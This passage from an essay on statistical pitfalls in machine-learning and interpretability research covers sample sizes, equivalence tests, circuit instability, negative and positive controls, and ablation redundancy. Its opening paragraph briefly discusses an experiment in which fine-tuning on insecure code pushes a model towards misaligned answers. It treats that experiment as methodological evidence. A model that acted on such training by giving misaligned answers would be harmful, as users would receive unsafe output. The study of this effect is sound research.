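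In another comparison, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on the same code presented as teaching material. On a measure based on the first training step, computed for 75 questions, the insecure version pushed the model further towards misaligned answers (p ≈ 0.0001). After training, a judge model rated 400 answers per version, and the difference had disappeared or even reversed. But those 400 answers came from only eight questions. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 400 would carry about as much information as 16 independent answers, far too few to show that the two versions have the same effect.

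Training runs add another level. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) examines claims that two training methods perform equally well. Its main example compares two ways of training an image model to recognise unfamiliar images. Performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. The two methods differed by less than 0.006, within the equivalence margin of 0.01. But with only two runs per method, TOST gave a p-value of 0.33, so it did not establish equivalence.

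The experiment could hardly have ended differently. Given the variation between those runs, Knopov and Shvai estimate that two runs per method would certify equivalence about 3% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes 12 runs per method, even if the methods are exactly equal. They split the variance of a method's average over n runs into two parts:

(variance between runs + noise from the test items) / n

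More test images reduce only the second part, just as more tokens per prompt do not reduce the differences between prompts. If every run uses the same test images, the runs can establish equivalence only for those images.

An analyst can ignore variation between training runs if the claim is about only one network. A claim about how models of this type generally work requires testing several networks, and the number of networks limits the evidence, no matter how many prompts each one processes.

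### Precise estimates that miss the signal

A narrow confidence interval does not prove that a sample is adequate. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes on a model's activations to predict its errors better than its output confidence alone could. For a small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the signal stayed close to the study's detection floor with fewer than about 400,000 training tokens and rose clearly above it with more than about 540,000.

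The estimates from the smaller samples varied little when Carmichael retrained the probe from different random starting points. The probes all learned from the same activations, so their agreement shows only that the training procedure is repeatable. An analyst who stopped at 300,000 tokens would have had a precise estimate of almost no signal. Carmichael used larger samples to check the models that had shown no signal, and still found none.

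A small sample can also guarantee that some directions look stable. *Invariant Features in Language Models* searches for directions in the activations that vary a lot when a prompt's meaning changes and little when only its wording changes, and ranks them by the ratio of the two. But it uses far fewer paraphrases than the activations have dimensions. With 20 paraphrases and 896 dimensions, for example, at least 876 independent directions show no variation between the original prompt and its paraphrases, because 20 differences can't span more than 20 dimensions.

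The ratio for such a direction would be infinite, so the method adds a small constant to the denominator. This keeps the ratio finite, but an analyst still can't tell from the ranking whether a direction is stable under paraphrase or the 20 paraphrases just happened not to disturb it. The method also has no test with a known error rate. The analyst could measure the selected directions on new paraphrases, for the same reason that features chosen for their small shifts need testing on new prompts.

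### Effects that change from prompt to prompt

Many studies of language models look for circuits instead of testing features for invariance. A common technique is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on a normal prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from a corrupted prompt, and measures how the output changes. The researcher can compute this change exactly for one pair of prompts, but generalising to other prompts introduces sampling error.

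Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed these exact effects for every connection in GPT-2 small on the task of identifying a sentence's indirect object. The effects varied greatly between prompts drawn from the same distribution, and the paper describes a component's effect as "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property".

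Circuit discovery is subject to this variation and adds to it. Researchers usually replace the exact effects with faster approximations based on gradients, average them over a data set, and keep the connections whose average effect is above some cut-off. The approximations add noise, and a connection just above the cut-off in one sample may be just below it in the next. Méloux and colleagues tested this on three tasks and three models by resampling the original data set 100 times with replacement and repeating the whole search on each sample. The resulting circuits were highly unstable. They also changed with the wording of the prompts and technical settings.

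Two prompt distributions can yield different circuits even if the model handles both in the same way. The difference between the circuits is informative only if it exceeds the difference between circuits found from two samples of one distribution. In 2024 Shi and colleagues introduced hypothesis tests for circuits, but Méloux and colleagues point out that these tests apply to a fixed circuit, so they don't measure how much the circuit would change with new data.

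Some apparent findings also show up in models that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software reported brain activity related to the people's emotions, because nobody had corrected for the number of tests. The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, using random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted whether it was positive better than chance.

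Correcting for multiple tests removes the weak correlations. Other effects are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network, so the paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model as a negative control, a case where the method should find nothing. The same control would be useful for invariance tests, because if features of a random network pass as often as features of the trained one, passing is little evidence of what the model has learned.

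A negative control guards against finding a difference that isn't there. When researchers report no difference, a positive control is more important, because it checks whether the method detects a difference that is known to exist.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues used such a control in their circuit study, and they were unusually open about what their tests could have missed. Each prompt contains five tokens, a sixth that follows them, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five again. The model has to produce the sixth. The researchers drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed all four. They extracted 75 circuits, using three independent sets of prompts per condition and five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

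Overlap here means the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits from the same band overlapped by 39 to 79% on average, depending on the model, and two from different bands overlapped by 37 to 76%. The gap was only 1 to 3 percentage points, although its confidence interval excluded zero in every model. Most of the apparent difference between bands would therefore have shown up between two samples from a single band.

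To test whether the remaining difference matters, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added connections had a special role in their own condition, they should have improved accuracy there more than elsewhere. They raised accuracy in their own condition by 0.12 to 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gain in the other conditions was 81 to 97% as large.

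The own-band advantage was small, at 0.016 to 0.029, but statistically significant in all five models. The study still concluded that there is no reliable evidence of specialised circuits, based on what happened when the researchers changed their method of ablation (switching off the connections outside a circuit) rather than on a plain failure to reject. Their main method, resampling, replaces an activation with its value from a corrupted prompt. They also tried replacing it with zero and with its average over corrupted prompts.

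| Model | Own-band advantage, resampling | Zero | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| 160M | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| 410M | 0.016 | −0.001 | 0.068 |
| 1B | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.069 |
| 1.4B | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.048 |

With average values, the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zeros it nearly disappeared in every model except the smallest. Makou and colleagues infer that resampling probably produced it. That inference seems too strong. With zeros, the three largest models could hardly do the task, and the extra connections raised accuracy by at most 0.004 on any band, so an own-band advantage could not have appeared.

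With average values, the estimated advantage in those three models was two to four times as large as with resampling, but it was not significant because the estimates were noisier. The large estimates may be unreliable, since the shared connections alone also stopped working under this method, but they don't show that the advantage disappears. Makou and colleagues rightly warn, when discussing a second task, that significance under one intervention and not another is no evidence that the two disagree.

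### What the circuit study's null result supports

The data support the claim that circuits from different frequency bands are largely interchangeable on this task, and that any advantage a circuit has on its own band is small compared with what the extra connections contribute to every band. They don't show that specialisation is absent.

Makou and colleagues describe their thresholds for 80% power (0.013 to 0.026) as nominal because the calculation treats the 15 differences per model as independent, although they come from only three sets of prompts. If the five differences within a set had a correlation of 0.5, the 15 would carry only as much information as five independent differences, and the thresholds would rise to at least 0.022 to 0.045. The same correlation would make the reported p-values too small, so the evidence for the own-band advantage would be weaker than it looks.

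For the second task, choosing between "is" and "are", they handled the correlation better. They shuffled the band labels only within each set of prompts and compared the real result with those from all 216 possible arrangements. The own-band advantage was between 0.002 and 0.019, and it remained significant only for the 410M model after correction for testing five models. With 216 arrangements, the smallest possible p-value is 1/216, or about 0.005, so three sets of prompts leave little room for strong evidence.

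Swapping activations provides separate support. The researchers took the activations at the last position of a prompt from one band and inserted them into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, and swaps within one band worked equally well, to within 0.004. However, they report these figures for the layer where swapping worked best, usually near the end of the network, where the model may already have computed the answer. The swap shows that the bands represent the answer in the same way, but the model may still arrive at it somewhat differently in different bands.

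The models did reach their final output later for rare tokens, about 78 to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61 to 72% for common ones. Exact invariance therefore fails, as Hansen expected it usually would, even though the circuits are nearly interchangeable. The study also treats a circuit as a set of connections between whole components, so it would not detect differences between individual features inside a component.

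The positive control tested whether the procedure could find specialised circuits where they exist. Makou and colleagues trained ten small networks on a task with two rules, chosen by the first token of the prompt. The network had to copy a token from the prompt under one rule, and ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table under the other. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, disabling one group of components harmed only the copying, and disabling another group harmed only the memorised answers.

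The procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated extractions under the same rule, and connections specific to one rule did not contribute to the other. This is good evidence that the procedure can detect two separate mechanisms. But the frequency study leaves open whether there is a slight difference, and a control whose mechanisms are almost completely separate can't answer that. A more demanding control would use networks in which the two rules share most of their components and measure how often the procedure detects the difference.

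The ten networks differed only in their random seeds, yet three failed to learn both rules and one learned them without the clean separation. Each Pythia model in the study is a single trained network, so the findings may not hold for another network trained the same way.

### A null result with an upper limit

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether language models can tell when someone has altered their activations. After each alteration, Ferrara asked the model whether its computation had changed, then compared its answers with those from matched runs without alterations. The main analysis covers 11,216 such pairs from two models.

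The models' answers distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. This would have counted as a success under an ordinary significance test, because the 95% confidence interval for a related measure of discrimination excluded zero. Ferrara instead reported the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would pass, a figure similar to Zhang and Yang's exclusion bound.

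At the 5% level, the advantage over guessing is below 0.11 percentage points of AUROC. No monitoring scheme could use an advantage that small, so the result is informative even without agreement on the exact margin. The pairs came from only 384 benchmark questions, about 29 per question, and Ferrara's standard errors account for this by resampling whole groups of related runs.

The study also shows that the activations contained information about the alteration, since a probe trained on them detected it with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in the other. As a positive control, Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report alterations of this kind. When tested with alterations it had not seen in training, the model answered correctly in all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs.

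The limit of 0.11 points covers only sampling error. Ferrara left out pairs that contained unusable answers. Counting those answers as reports of no change would have moved the measure of discrimination by 32 times its original value and reversed its sign. The interval therefore greatly understates the uncertainty about how to score the answers.

The result also depends on which output the analyst examines. In practically every run, one of the models answered that nothing had changed, so its answers could not distinguish altered runs from unaltered ones. But its stated confidence was lower after an alteration and distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. A test that used only the yes-or-no answers could not detect this difference, much as a t-test cannot detect a change in variance.

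### When ablation has no effect

Direct intervention seems to avoid these problems. An analyst can remove a feature and check whether the output changes, instead of inferring the feature's role from stable relationships. If the output changes, the feature has an effect on that prompt, and no significance test is needed to establish it. Intervention can also separate the effects of two features that nearly always occur together, which an invariance test on recorded activations may be unable to do.

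However, "removing the feature had no effect" is another null result. If the output stays the same on all 50 independent prompts tested, the feature could still affect the output on up to about 6% of prompts, at the 95% confidence level. When effects vary in sign, large effects on individual prompts may also average to nearly zero.

Redundancy is a harder problem because more prompts don't help. Suppose that A, the direction that tracks plural subjects, has a duplicate elsewhere in the network, and that either one is enough to produce "are". Removing just one of them doesn't change the output, although the model relies on the pair. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and regards it as the main difficulty for causal methods. Earlier research found similar behavior in real networks, where disabling an important attention head can lead other heads to contribute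 more and make up for the loss.

Redundancy may also explain why repeated searches produce such different circuits. Makou and colleagues use a search that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. If two connections can replace each other, a small difference between prompts may determine which one the search keeps.

Analysts can test for redundancy by removing features jointly, but this soon becomes impractical when many features could be involved. They can also start from a corrupted prompt and restore one feature at a time. If either A or its duplicate is sufficient, restoring either one brings back the correct verb, so both show an effect. If both are needed, restoring only one has no effect, but removing either one impairs the model's performance. Using both removal and restoration therefore covers cases that either method would miss alone.

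Researchers can also combine interventions with tests of stability. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used interventions to locate the features through which a model solves a task, then checked whether those features predicted the model's mistakes on unfamiliar prompts. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price was within a given range, and the unfamiliar prompts used a lira sign instead of a dollar sign. Across five tasks, the best method based on causal features improved the average AUROC by about 14% over earlier methods.

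Huang and colleagues start with causal features and infer that these will be stable, the direction of reasoning that Bühlmann traces back to Haavelmo. They measure the stability directly on new distributions. Their results support using causal features for prediction, but they don't show that a feature which looks stable across prompt distributions is likely to be a cause.
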